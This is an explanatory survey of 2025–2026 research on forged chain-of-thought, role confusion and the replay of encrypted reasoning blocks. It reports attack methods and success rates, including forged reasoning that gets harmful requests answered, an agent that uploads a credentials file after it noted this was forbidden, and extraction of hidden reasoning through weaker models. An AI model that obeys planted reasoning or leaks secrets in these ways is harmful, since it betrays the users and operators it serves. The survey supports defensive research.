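- rambling with no information about the problem
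- reasoning about an entirely different problem
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the problem
- an attempt at the right problem with mistakes that lead to a wrong answer

Their main tests used five versions of DeepSeek's R1-Distill, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers first showed a model the problem and the bad reasoning and asked whether the reasoning was useful. Most models did well, and the larger ones did better, but all of them had trouble spotting an attempt that contained mistakes. Then the researchers put the same text at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue.

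Every kind of bad reasoning lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. The gap between recognising bad reasoning and ignoring it was largest when the reasoning was about a different problem. The large models almost always recognised such text as useless when asked about it, but followed it when it replaced their own reasoning.

When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of the reasoning about a different problem, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. They found similar patterns in two other families of models. The larger models were more likely to continue the inserted line of reasoning.

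Reasoning models often stop to doubt themselves. Yang and colleagues found such doubt in 29 of the 30 failures they read from the 70-billion-parameter model on these short insertions, but the model was only rechecking its steps within the wrong problem. In 16 of 30 successes, the doubt led it back to the user's question.

Telling the models in advance to look for mistakes in their reasoning made almost no difference. Ending the inserted text with an expression of doubt helped more, particularly when that text was a mistaken attempt or full-length reasoning about an altered problem. In those two cases it raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

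These are small models from early 2025, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the models that companies sell now. The gap between the two tasks is more interesting, although the first task was easier because the researchers had told the model which kind of fault to look for. The gap shows that a model can be able to judge a text but fail to do so when the text takes the place of its own reasoning. An operator could therefore give a suspicious trace to a separate model to examine as a document.

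### Noticing that somebody else wrote it

Models sometimes disown text in their own turns. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published by Anthropic in 2025, Lindsey (2026) prefilled Claude's reply with an out-of-place word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Claude described the word as an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern representing "bread" to Claude's activations from before the prefilled reply, as if Claude had already been thinking about bread. This time, Claude accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model judged the word partly by comparing it with its own earlier internal state. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and some other models showed it more weakly.

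This is possible even though a model keeps no record of what it has written, because it can recompute its internal state whenever it processes the conversation again. The state just before the inserted word reflects what the model was likely to write there, and "bread" doesn't fit. An insertion that the model might well have written itself would be much harder for it to notice.

Researchers have since measured how often newer models notice reasoning they did not write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred independent or big-budget video games, and kept the questions on which a model always made the same choice. They then inserted the beginning of an argument for the other option into the model's reasoning and let the model finish. If the model returned to its usual choice,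 they called this resistance. Afterwards they asked the model whether all of its earlier text was its own, and counted the answer "not me" as detection.

Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the inserted reasoning in 48.6% of cases and detected it in about 35%. It never disowned text that it had written. In roughly 24% of cases the model both detected and resisted the insertion, in 25% it went back to its usual choice without identifying the text as foreign, in 11% it identified the text but went along with it anyway, and in roughly 40% it did neither.

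Other models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, hardly ever detected anything.

Anthropic's API doesn't let outsiders write into Claude's real reasoning, so Wang and colleagues switched the reasoning off and put the text in the visible reply, inside tags that marked it as thinking. Claude may respond differently to text in its actual reasoning section, so the study doesn't show what it would do with a forged reasoning block that a server had accepted.

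Detection and resistance also seem to depend on different things. When another model had reworded the inserted text, the odds that Claude Opus 4.5 would detect it were nearly five times as high, but the rewording had essentially no effect on whether it resisted. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference. Much of the resistance may therefore be the model returning to that preference without suspecting tampering. This would offer little protection in the many agent tasks where the model has no settled preference, such as choosing between two similar flights.

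Detection depended heavily on how the researchers worded the question. With the most favourable wording, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. But warning models beforehand that someone else might have written part of their text also made them disown more of what they had written themselves. In a test on records of programming work, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful attempts along with those of other models.

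Some apparent detection was based on hidden tags rather than the writing. In one set of records, the researchers' software had accidentally left these tags in messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as grounds for its verdict, and removing them changed the results substantially.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, avoided the problem of imitation tags by using four open-weight models whose real reasoning can be edited: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. They altered half of the traces, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They told the models that a trace might have been altered and asked whether it had been.

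The models were generally only modestly more accurate than chance, and often the difference was not statistically significant. This was true in many tests even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a trace or replaced the whole trace with another model's. When the researchers didn't warn the models about possible changes, accuracy was no better than chance.

The models were also no better with their own traces than with those of other models. Napa and colleagues infer that the models were noticing oddities in the reasoning and had no special knowledge of what they would write. The results of a further test are consistent with this. The researchers told the models that a trace contained one irrelevant extra step and asked where it was. On a set of general-knowledge and science questions, the models found the step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. They located missing or reworded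 steps in only a few per cent of cases.

Lindsey's experiment suggests that a model can consult its own internal state, while Napa and colleagues found no sign that self-knowledge gave models an advantage. The results are compatible because the experiments tested different models on different tasks, and a single absurd word is much easier to reject than one altered step in a long calculation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are sceptical of the broader claims about introspection, arguing that a model's behaviour alone cannot show whether it is examining its internal state or only matching surface cues.

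Attackers can remove surface cues that would otherwise be enough to detect tampering. Wang and colleagues found that Claude was less likely to flag inserted text when the writer had imitated examples of Claude's own responses.

A security measure would also have to work when nobody has asked the model to look for tampering. Wang and colleagues replaced earlier replies in ordinary conversations and simply asked 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 flagged any reply as not their own, and they did so rarely.

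A genuine reasoning block copied into another traveller's conversation would be even harder to detect by its style, because the model did write it. The only clue would be a mismatch with what the second traveller had said.

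## 2026: text that imitates reasoning from outside the reasoning channel

Even if a provider rejected every altered or invented reasoning block, its models would still be vulnerable to chain-of-thought forgery. In the travel example, the airline does this by describing its flights in the style of the agent's own thinking.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, attributes the problem to how models work out who is speaking. It argues that models infer this largely from style, even though role markers state it, and that text which sounds like a trusted role gains that role's authority. The paper calls this mistake role confusion. Reasoning is a useful role to imitate because a model has to rely on its earlier conclusions. There would be little point in reasoning first if the model re-examined each conclusion before acting on it.

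### Harmful requests and data theft

The researchers first tried the attack on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. For each request, a separate language model wrote a passage that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that the request was acceptable. The researchers sent both in a single user message. They needed no access to the target model's parameters and didn't refine the text after a refusal.

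The second test used an agent that could run commands on a computer holding a file of credentials. The user asked it to summarise a web page that contained a prompt injection, a hidden command to send the file to an outside server. The researchers used two versions of each of 100 Wikipedia pages, one with only the command and one that also had a paragraph of forged reasoning to justify it.

| Test | Models | Success without forged reasoning | Success with forged reasoning |
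|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini | 0–4% | Over 80% |
| Harmful requests | GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 | 0–4% | 17–52% |
| Data theft | gpt-oss-20b | 26% | 56–70% |
| Data theft | The other models tested | 0–2% | 56–70% |

Across the six models, forged reasoning succeeded on about 60% of the harmful requests. The data-theft figures count attempts to upload the file, whether or not the upload worked. In a transcript the paper presents as typical, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent had noted that uploading secrets was not allowed. It uploaded them anyway after reading the forged justification.

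All of these are OpenAI models, and several were trained to reason about safety rules before answering, which might make them especially vulnerable to an attack that supplies a false rule. The researchers therefore tried the harmful requests on three models from other companies. The attack worked even more often, succeeding on 92% of attempts with GLM-4.6, 84% with Kimi K2 and 74% with MiniMax-M2. They give no baseline for these three, so it isn't clear how many of the requests the models would have answered without the forgery.

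### The same argument in a different style

To test whether the forged passages worked because they were persuasive, Ye and colleagues replaced the justifications with absurd ones based on irrelevant facts about the user or the time of day. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%.

They then did the reverse, using a language model to rewrite each plausible passage in ordinary prose that kept the argument but removed the features typical of the target model's reasoning. Average success fell from 61% to 10%. A nonsensical argument in the right style was thus about six times as effective as a plausible one in the wrong style, which is hard to explain if the models were evaluating the arguments.

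The rewriting changed many things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which changes mattered. On gpt-oss-20b, the researchers also altered one feature of the style at a time, and the attack's success rate fell by 3 to 35 percentage points depending on the feature. Replacing a single common phrase lowered it by 19 points. The starting rate for that model is uncertain because the paper reports 61% here and above 80% in the main test, but the fall to 10% is large from either figure.

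### Measuring who the model takes to be speaking

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model has misjudged the source of a text, so the researchers looked at its activations. They used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's internal numbers.

They took neutral passages from the web and placed identical copies between the markers for each role. Because the words were the same in every copy, the probe could learn only the difference that the markers made. For a token t with activations hₜ, the probe gives a probability for each role. The probability that the token belongs to the model's own reasoning is its CoTness, short for "chain-of-thought-ness":

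CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ)

Userness is the corresponding probability for user text.

The researchers applied the probe to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct markers in place, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages averaged 3% and the model's replies 5%. When they deleted every marker, the reasoning still scored 83%, although a probe that had learned only the effect of markers should have found nothing. When they put the whole conversation between user markers, the reasoning scored 85% on CoTness and 2% on Userness. The style produced the same internal signal as the markers and overrode them when the two conflicted.

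They found a similar pattern when they tested four open-weight models on text written by real users. Even when the markers labelled this text as tool output, its average Userness was between 76% and 88%, depending on the model.

The forged passages from the StrongREJECT test averaged 79% CoTness in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten passages. The researchers pooled the 626 attempts from both versions and grouped them by score. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest. The probe measures CoTness before the model generates any of its response, so the score can predict whether an attack will succeed.

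They also tested ordinary prompt injections, which imitate a user. They kept the hidden command fixed and varied the text around it, using 212 framings. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

### Whether confusion causes the success

In replies on the forum LessWrong, Ye, who posts as charlescye, defended the claim that role confusion causes these attacks to succeed. Ye argued that success can't have raised the Userness score, because the score comes first, and that the command's content can't explain the difference, because the command never changed. Any other common cause would have to respond to both real role markers and false claims about the speaker, and also affect compliance. Ye argued that such a cause would be the model's sense of role, or part of it.

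The last step is less certain than the others. A framing might raise Userness and separately make the command stand out from the rest of the page, and the paper's statistics don't rule this out. After controlling for the claimed role, a 30-percentage-point increase in Userness was associated with about six times the odds of success. But commands framed as coming from the user also succeeded more often than their Userness alone would predict, so either the probe misses part of how the model identifies roles or the framing has some other effect.

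The case is weaker for forged reasoning. Ye concedes that rewriting a passage changes many things, and that CoTness didn't predict success well among passages in the same style. Much of the rise from 9% to 90% may therefore come from the difference between original and rewritten versions, a difference the style-removal test had already shown.

A follow-up post, *steering role confusion*, suggests that the probes may not measure the changes in activations that make a model misjudge a text. Ye agrees that they measure a consequence of the model's sense of role. The researchers had tried steering, pushing the activations in the direction found by a probe to see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. The early results were good but didn't hold up. A high score may therefore be a useful warning of an attack even if lowering it directly wouldn't stop the attack.

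Nearly all the measurements of CoTness come from gpt-oss-20b. According to the researchers' write-up of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, last updated in June 2026, that model separates its roles unusually cleanly, and other models less often separate reasoning clearly from the other roles.

### A warning that made little difference

A model could follow a forged passage because it misidentifies the passage as its own reasoning. It could also correctly identify the passage as text from a user or a web page and follow it anyway, in violation of the rules about which sources to trust. More training on those rules could fix the second problem but would do little for the first, because the model would already be applying the rules correctly to a source it had misidentified.

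Ye later tried a simple defence. He added a system prompt telling the models to watch for manipulative user messages, especially imitated reasoning, then repeated the attack with a different set of harmful requests, called ClearHarm.

| Model | Success without the warning | Success with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 96% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 83% |

The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but still failed to recognise the forgery. Ye takes this as a sign that they understood the instruction but could not tell that it applied.

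That is a reasonable reading, but the test doesn't establish it. A model that doesn't mention a forgery may still have noticed it, since the experiments on inserted reasoning found that models seldom mention what has influenced them. The warning also gave the models no way to tell imitated reasoning from real reasoning. Asking a model who wrote the passage would be a more direct test. If it answered "the user" but had complied anyway, that would point to disobedience.

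In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with tool outputs that contained imitated user messages. They asked the model who had sent each part of the output. It named the wrong sender for the injected parts that had fooled it and the right sender for everything else. This result supports the perception account more strongly than the warning test does, although it concerns imitated users rather than imitated reasoning.

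Models can also obey the wrong party when nobody has disguised the source of the instructions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models system instructions that conflicted with the user's. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system in only 10% of these trials, yet the researchers could read a signal in its activations about how it was resolving the conflict. Role confusion is probably the better explanation for forged reasoning, but it shouldn't be used to explain every case in which a model obeys the wrong party.

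### Newer models

In their June write-up, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models could by then mostly resist chain-of-thought forgery, but they give no figures. They also think the models resist it in the wrong way, by learning to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. The worry is that a model that distrusts imitated reasoning may also come to distrust its real reasoning, so that a developer who reads the trace would learn less about what the model will do. Ye describes the evidence for this as anecdotal.

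Recent open-weight models remain vulnerable to varying degrees. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (November 2026), Illendula, Livingston and colleagues asked agents to summarise a business document containing a hidden attack. One attack tried to make the agent hand control of its machine to an outside server, which then read secrets from the machine. The other tried to make the agent insert a backdoor into a company's code. Some documents stated the task as an ordinary instruction. Others stated it in the style of the target model's own reasoning, with or without imitation markers (typed text resembling the real markers around reasoning). The researchers ran each combination 50 times and read every transcript.

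| Target and attack | Ordinary instruction | Own reasoning style | Own reasoning style with imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, remote control | 0% | 8% | 42% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, backdoor | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| GLM-5.2, remote control | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| GLM-5.2, backdoor | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary instruction failed in all 400 runs, including those with imitation markers. But the documents differed in content as well as style. The researchers took the imitated reasoning from traces in which the same model carried out the task, so it also contained a plan that suited that model. They acknowledge that this could account for part of the effect.

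A user who read only the agent's final reply would also usually not learn of the attack. When a document contained an ordinary instruction, the agents nearly always pointed it out in their final replies. When it contained text in the target's own reasoning style with imitation markers, 68% to 100% of replies didn't mention it. Many of these unmentioned attacks had failed, so the omission doesn't mean that the agent had obeyed.

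An attacker needs samples of a model's reasoning to imitate it. Anyone can get these from an open-weight model. Closed providers make samples harder to get by hiding the raw traces, but Ye and colleagues got some hidden reasoning to appear in the models' visible replies. An attacker may not need to match the target model's style exactly. Reasoning in GLM-5.2's style, with imitation markers, succeeded against MiniMax-M2.5 in 14% to 20% of runs, though MiniMax's style almost never worked on GLM.

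The claim about style needs some adjustment because the imitation markers had a large effect on MiniMax. Edelman and colleagues separated the two kinds of cue by testing models on conversations with misleading content but no false markers, and on others with false markers around random text. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by the content, while Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by content but failed when the markers were false. Models seem to rely on a mixture of cues that an attacker can write, with the mixture varying from one model to another.

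The same researchers found that fake user messages combining both cues still easily deceive the newest closed models. In simple office and household tasks, these messages succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they succeeded 72.5% of the time. On a standard benchmark of malicious tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks when the user asked directly and 29.7% when the request was hidden in a tool's output. The attacker in these tests could insert any text into the tool's output, which some real tools would prevent.

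These results show that resisting one kind of imitation, as Ye and colleagues report the leading closed models do, is weak evidence that a model can tell who is speaking. Edelman and colleagues didn't test whether Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.4 would accept imitated reasoning.

### Defences

Removing imitation markers from everything a model reads would have prevented most, but not all, of the successful attacks on MiniMax. Illendula and colleagues also tried short, generic passages on three other models that were instructed to protect a database of customer records.

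| Model | Leaks without imitation markers | Leaks with them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 11.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8% | 13.4% |

They warn that removing the markers can also move leaks from the answer to the reasoning trace, where a filter that checks only answers would miss them. By their percentages, leaks that appeared only in the reasoning rose from about 18 to 33 per 1,000 runs on Qwen3.8-27B but fell from about 19 to 11 on GLM-5.3-Flash. Because both models still had such leaks, a filter has to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

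Developers can also train models on examples of the attack. Edelman and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B, which both misleading content and false markers had fooled completely. After training against misleading content, the model resisted new examples of that kind but still accepted most false markers. Training against false markers gave it no protection against misleading content. They also built a much smaller model to observe the change during training. As it learned to ignore misleading content, its attention shifted to markers, but it didn't learn to tell real ones from false ones.

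Illendula and colleagues suggest a classifier that flags any incoming text written in the deployed model's reasoning style. It would have to handle harmless cases, such as a user who pastes in an old trace and asks for an explanation.

Edelman and colleagues propose a probe instead. The server always has a record of where each piece of text came from, so it can compare that with the source the probe reads from the model's activations and raise an alarm when they differ. The researchers trained the probe on artificial conversations made of random tokens, with no attacks. It separated clean tool outputs from successful injections almost perfectly, and did better than probes trained on real attacks. Asking the model who had sent the text was far less robust, because an attacker could include an instruction to give the wrong answer.

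The probe distinguishes tool output from everything else. It might therefore catch forged reasoning in a web page, though the researchers tested it only on text that imitates users. As built, it wouldn't catch forged reasoning in a user's message, since neither the true source nor the imitated one is a tool. It also needs access to activations, which the travel company doesn't have when it uses a provider's API.

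The company can still watch what its agent does. Illendula and colleagues recommend checking tool calls and flagging actions that don't fit the task. If the traveller has only asked why the agent passed over a cheaper flight, the company should stop any new call to the booking tool, however good the reasoning behind it sounds.

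## May 2026: genuine reasoning blocks are accepted in the wrong conversation

In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green was connecting an agent program called OpenClaw to Claude when he got an error message about the signature in a thinking block. He reasoned that if providers signed these blocks, tampering with them must matter for security, and he spent a weekend testing the reasoning blocks that Anthropic and OpenAI return. Green (2026) published the results on 29 May in *Fooling around with encrypted reasoning blobs*, a post he later retitled *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*.

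### What the blocks look like from outside

The core of each block was a long string of random-looking characters. Its length increased with the amount of reasoning, which suggests that it contains the trace itself and not just a reference to a copy on the server. Any change to the encrypted data caused a recognisable error when Green sent the block back. These observations point to authenticated encryption, although nobody without the key can confirm it. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* already described the contents of Claude's signatures as encrypted.

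Green's diagram of OpenAI's block assumes that it follows Fernet, a public standard for encrypted tokens, and he called the diagram partly a guess. *Codex App*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the guess some support, because a customer there quotes an encrypted block that starts with "gAAA". Fernet tokens start this way because they open with a fixed version number and a timestamp that begins with zeros. If Green is right, OpenAI's format has no place for associated data, so any check on the account would have to use something stored inside the encrypted content.

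Anthropic's block was more complicated. One of its fields was 64 bytes long, the length of several common digital signatures. In the first version of the post, Green suspected the field might be a signature, but after running tests he concluded that it did not appear to be. If he is right, the travel company can't check for itself that a block came from Claude.

### Replays in other sessions and accounts

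Green then left the blocks unmodified and sent them back where they did not belong.

| Where Green sent the block | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Out of order in the same session | Accepted | Accepted |
| A different session | Accepted | Accepted |
| A different account | Accepted | Accepted |
| A different model | Accepted | "Fussy", with no details |

The servers accepted these replays without a visible error. Anthropic forbids developers from rearranging reasoning blocks, but that rule covers only the latest assistant message, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with what Green saw.

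The cross-account result for OpenAI is more surprising because its servers had been rejecting blocks from other organisations since at least February, when Kankute and colleagues reported the organisation-mismatch error. The customer in *Codex App* got the error after reaching a usage limit under a ChatGPT login and trying to continue the same session with a personal API key.

Green doesn't explain the difference in his post. His accounts may have belonged to the same organisation, in which case the OpenAI replays would show only that colleagues can use each other's blocks. OpenAI may also have applied the check to only some kinds of request. Later evidence favours Green's broader reading. In July, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues found that OpenAI's models still processed blocks from strangers' accounts (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026).

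### One key for every customer

Green inferred from the cross-account replays that each provider was probably using a single global key. If every account had its own key and the server chose the key according to who sent the request, the travel company's block would be sealed with the travel company's key. When a hotel chain sent that block from its own account, the server would use the hotel chain's key, the authenticity check would fail, and the hotel chain would get the same kind of error as for an altered block. Green got no error, so the server must have used a key that worked for a block from either account, and the simplest arrangement that fits is one key for all accounts.

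The same test shows that the server was not using the sender's account number as associated data, because decryption would otherwise have failed even with a shared key.

This inference is only probable, because a block could carry a label that identifies which key the server should use, regardless of who sends it. Each customer could then have a separate key, and the replays would still succeed. Panfilov and colleagues also concluded that the providers appeared to use one global key, but they too lacked access to the providers' internal systems, and no provider had published a detailed description of its scheme.

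In its error message, OpenAI's server reported that the block recorded the wrong organisation, so it must have been able to read that record. Kankute and colleagues assumed that OpenAI encrypted each organisation's reasoning with that organisation's own key, but trying the wrong key would show only that decryption had failed. A participant in *Codex App* inferred that the blocks have an outer layer of encryption or disguise common to all customers. There could still be a layer specific to each organisation inside it.

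A shared key matters most to customers with zero-data-retention agreements. It doesn't break Anthropic's promise not to store their data, since the customer stores the block and Anthropic stores only the key. But Green pointed out that everyone's reasoning is then encrypted with one key that seldom changes. Somebody who stole that key could read any customer's blocks they obtained, for example from a backup. If each customer had a separate key, a stolen key would expose only one customer. A provider could also destroy a departing customer's key, which would make every remaining copy of that customer's blocks unreadable.

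Sharing a key also reduces the safety margin of Anthropic's 12-byte nonces. If the server picks them at random, encrypting a trillion blocks under one key gives about a 1 in 160,000 chance that a nonce repeats. Dividing those blocks evenly among a million accounts with separate keys would lower the chance of a repeat under any of the keys to about 1 in 160 billion.

Someone who had copied a customer's blocks might not need to steal the key. If the server accepts blocks from any account, it will decrypt the copied blocks for whoever sends them. It passes the decrypted text to a model, not to the sender, so the danger depends on what the model does with it.

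### Accepted blocks and influential blocks

If the server returns no error, the sender knows that the block passed the server's checks but not whether the model received it. Developers had run into this problem before Green's post. In *How stateless is reasoning.encrypted_content?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether blocks would work across several companies that offer OpenAI's models. One participant posted a block for others to try, but nobody took up the offer. The same participant warned that a sender might not be able to tell whether OpenAI had dropped the block.

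Some Claude models, such as Haiku 4.5, receive no reasoning from finished turns, so the server can accept an old block and silently discard it. A block that reaches the model may still have no effect on the answer.

Green therefore looked for output that could only have come from the replayed block. He usually found none, and models varied widely in how they treated the blocks. The clearest exception was GPT-5.5, which reasoned about a social security number in one session. When Green replayed the encrypted block in a new session on a different account, the same number appeared in the output, although he had not asked for it in the new conversation.

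A model is very unlikely to produce the same nine-digit number twice by chance, unless the number is a stock example such as 123-45-6789. The case is good evidence that reasoning from one account can reach a model in another and change what it writes. We can infer little from it about how often this happens, because Green reported no success rate.

It also doesn't amount to stealing a secret, since Green controlled both sessions. He tried to go further by getting one session to think about highly sensitive information and another to print it. He found some evidence that the encrypted blocks contained the information. But when he had also told the model not to reveal it, the model mostly obeyed, even after he replayed the block in another session. This may be because the block contained both the secret and the model's decision to keep it.

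Green remained convinced that some wording would extract the hidden reasoning, but he couldn't prove it and invited others to try. In July, Panfilov and colleagues succeeded by replaying the blocks to weaker models from the same provider.

Green also found that a model could leak a secret it had been told to withhold. If someone asked it to do more work for one value of the secret than for another, the length of its reasoning or its response time could reveal the value. He hoped to use this to recover the providers' own hidden instructions, but concluded that neither GPT nor Claude has any when customers use the API. Both models' responses included claims that such instructions existed and, after further prompting, plausible made-up versions. Text that looks like a leaked secret is therefore weak evidence of a leak unless the experimenter already knows the secret. The social security number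 was stronger evidence because Green could check it by comparing the two sessions.

### A warning for developers

Green saw a practical risk for applications that let the public chat with a model. These applications normally add the user's words to the stored conversation and send everything to the provider in JSON, a text format for structured data. A user who can insert JSON into that conversation can add a reasoning block.

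The travel company's website would be vulnerable if it kept the conversation in the traveller's browser and forwarded whatever the browser sent back. A malicious traveller could use their own API account to get a genuine reasoning block in which the model concluded that a customer was owed a refund. If the traveller added that block to the conversation with the booking agent, the provider's server would accept it, and the agent might treat the conclusion as its own.

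The company can prevent this by storing the conversation on its own server and accepting only the text of a new message from the browser. Its software should also always treat that text as plain text, even if it contains JSON.

An application with this flaw would be vulnerable even if providers rejected every replayed block. The traveller could still rewrite the agent's earlier replies or invent a tool result saying that the refund had been approved, because both are plain text. The encrypted block mainly helps to hide the tampering, since an employee reviewing the conversation would notice an invented tool result more easily than a false conclusion in a block that the company can't read.

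### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

Green reported the replays and the side channel (the leak through length and timing) to both companies through their bug bounty programmes. OpenAI called his report unreproducible, and he sent his scripts too late. Anthropic said it saw no security implications in either result, though it might change its documentation to tell application developers to be more careful.

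Panfilov and colleagues later attributed Anthropic's view to providers in general, but Green had attributed it only to Anthropic in his post. Green called Anthropic's decision fine, except that it relied on application developers. He still thought both companies should stop accepting blocks across sessions and accounts, though he couldn't say what harm accepting them would cause. More detailed proposals for tying blocks to their conversations came in August.

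Anthropic had fair reasons in May not to treat the replays as an emergency. Green had not obtained anyone else's secrets, and his clearest example came from GPT-5.5, not Claude. Attacking a chat application also required a flaw in the application itself. Stricter checks cause problems for honest customers who shorten their conversations or move them between platforms. Anthropic's signature errors in January had shown how a failed check can interrupt customers' work.

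But the claim of "no security implications" went further than the evidence allowed. Anthropic's server had accepted one account's hidden reasoning in another account, and Green had shown with GPT-5.5 that replayed reasoning could affect a model's output. He had failed to extract secrets over a weekend, but that was weak evidence that nobody could. Yang and colleagues had also found in 2025 that models often follow inserted reasoning even though they can recognise it as useless when asked about it. Anthropic could investigate much more easily than Green, because it could decrypt the blocks and compare them with what each of its models printed.

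The company could also have decided separately whether to tie blocks to accounts and whether to tie them to conversations. Tying a block to its conversation is difficult when customers legitimately edit the history. An account is simpler to check because the server already identifies the account that sent each request, although customers with several accounts would need a way to link them.

OpenAI's answer is harder to judge. If its staff tried a replay between two organisations and got the mismatch error, they had a reason to call the report unreproducible, but Green doesn't say what they tried. Still, he had reported hidden content from one account appearing in another, and running his scripts would have been an easy way to find out whether the organisation check had a gap.

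A warning in the documentation could help developers keep foreign blocks out of their applications, but not help a customer whose blocks someone else had already copied.

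## August 2026: other models reveal encrypted reasoning and obey planted blocks

In May, Green was convinced that some wording would make a model print its hidden reasoning, but he hadn't found one. On 10 August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues published a way around the problem. They replayed a model's reasoning blocks to a cheaper model from the same provider, which was much easier to prompt into copying them out than the model that had produced them. They also used replay to put hidden instructions into a model's reasoning.

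The team came from research institutes, mostly in Tübingen, and from two companies, AI Sequrity and Snyk. They tested the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July as ordinary customers and spent about $30,000 on requests.

### Whose blocks each model could read

Panfilov and colleagues distinguish three kinds of compatibility. Cross-session compatibility lets a customer reorder blocks or reuse them in another conversation, which honest customers need when they trim or edit a long history. Cross-user compatibility lets a customer send a block from another customer's account, which people need when they download a published agent session and continue it. Cross-model compatibility lets one model read another model's reasoning, so the travel company could start a conversation on Claude Opus and finish it on the cheaper Sonnet without losing the reasoning.

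The table shows the results of replaying blocks between models in July 2026. A model counts as using a block only if it responded to the reasoning inside; the absence of an error message is not enough.

| Receiving model | Blocks it used |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Those of all six Claude models tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Those of every Claude model tested except Fable 5 |
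| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Those of all six OpenAI models tested |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini | Only their own |
| Six Gemini models | Those of all six |

The table shows that some blocks worked only in certain models, although the researchers call the blocks "fully compatible" in their abstract. Fable 5's reasoning worked only in Fable 5, and OpenAI's older models could not read the newer ones' blocks. Even one of Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, didn't respond to reasoning from the Gemini 2.5 series, though that result is not in the table.

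The exception for Fable 5 suggests that Anthropic could already restrict a block to one model. This exception stopped attackers from using weaker Claude models to read Fable 5's reasoning, but Fable 5 still accepted reasoning from all the other Claude models, including Haiku 4.5. That matters for planted instructions, where the attacker wants the stronger model to read a block from elsewhere.

Green had found that Claude accepted blocks from other models less readily than OpenAI's models did, though he gave no details. In July, only Fable 5's blocks caused this difficulty. Claude models differ in which part of a conversation they accept old reasoning from, so Green may have put some blocks where the receiving model ignored them. Anthropic may also have changed its checks between May and July.

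### A weaker model as the way in

A model receives its earlier reasoning as plain text, so anyone who can get the model to repeat that text can read the reasoning without the key. Providers train their strongest models to refuse such requests, and filter both requests and answers. Their cheaper models had weaker defences, but the servers also decrypted the stronger models' blocks for these cheaper models.

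For each provider, Panfilov and colleagues chose the weakest model that could read the blocks they wanted. These were Haiku 4.5 for Claude, GPT-5.6 Luna for OpenAI and Gemini Robotics 1.6 for Google. One fixed request worked on Haiku 4.5 throughout the main test, while Luna required different requests for different blocks, repeated attempts and ways around OpenAI's safeguards against distillation. The weaker model's own training could therefore make the reasoning harder to extract, but it did not prevent extraction.

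Providers would also have had trouble noticing the attack. Suppose an attacker asks Opus 4.8 an ordinary programming question, keeps the encrypted block and replays it to Haiku 4.5. Staff who monitor Opus 4.8 for attempts to extract its reasoning will find only the programming question. If the attacker takes the block from a published log instead, they never send Opus 4.8 a request for staff to find.

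The researchers estimate that decoding 10,000 traces with Haiku 4.5 would cost only about $720, assuming 12,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per trace. Producing the reasoning is more expensive, but the person who published the log may already have paid for it.

### How close the recovered text was to the original

Nobody outside the providers has the original traces, so the researchers couldn't compare the recovered text with them word for word. They compared lengths. Providers charge for reasoning by the token, and the bill therefore gives the length of each hidden trace:

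fidelity ratio = tokens in the recovered text / reasoning tokens reported by the API

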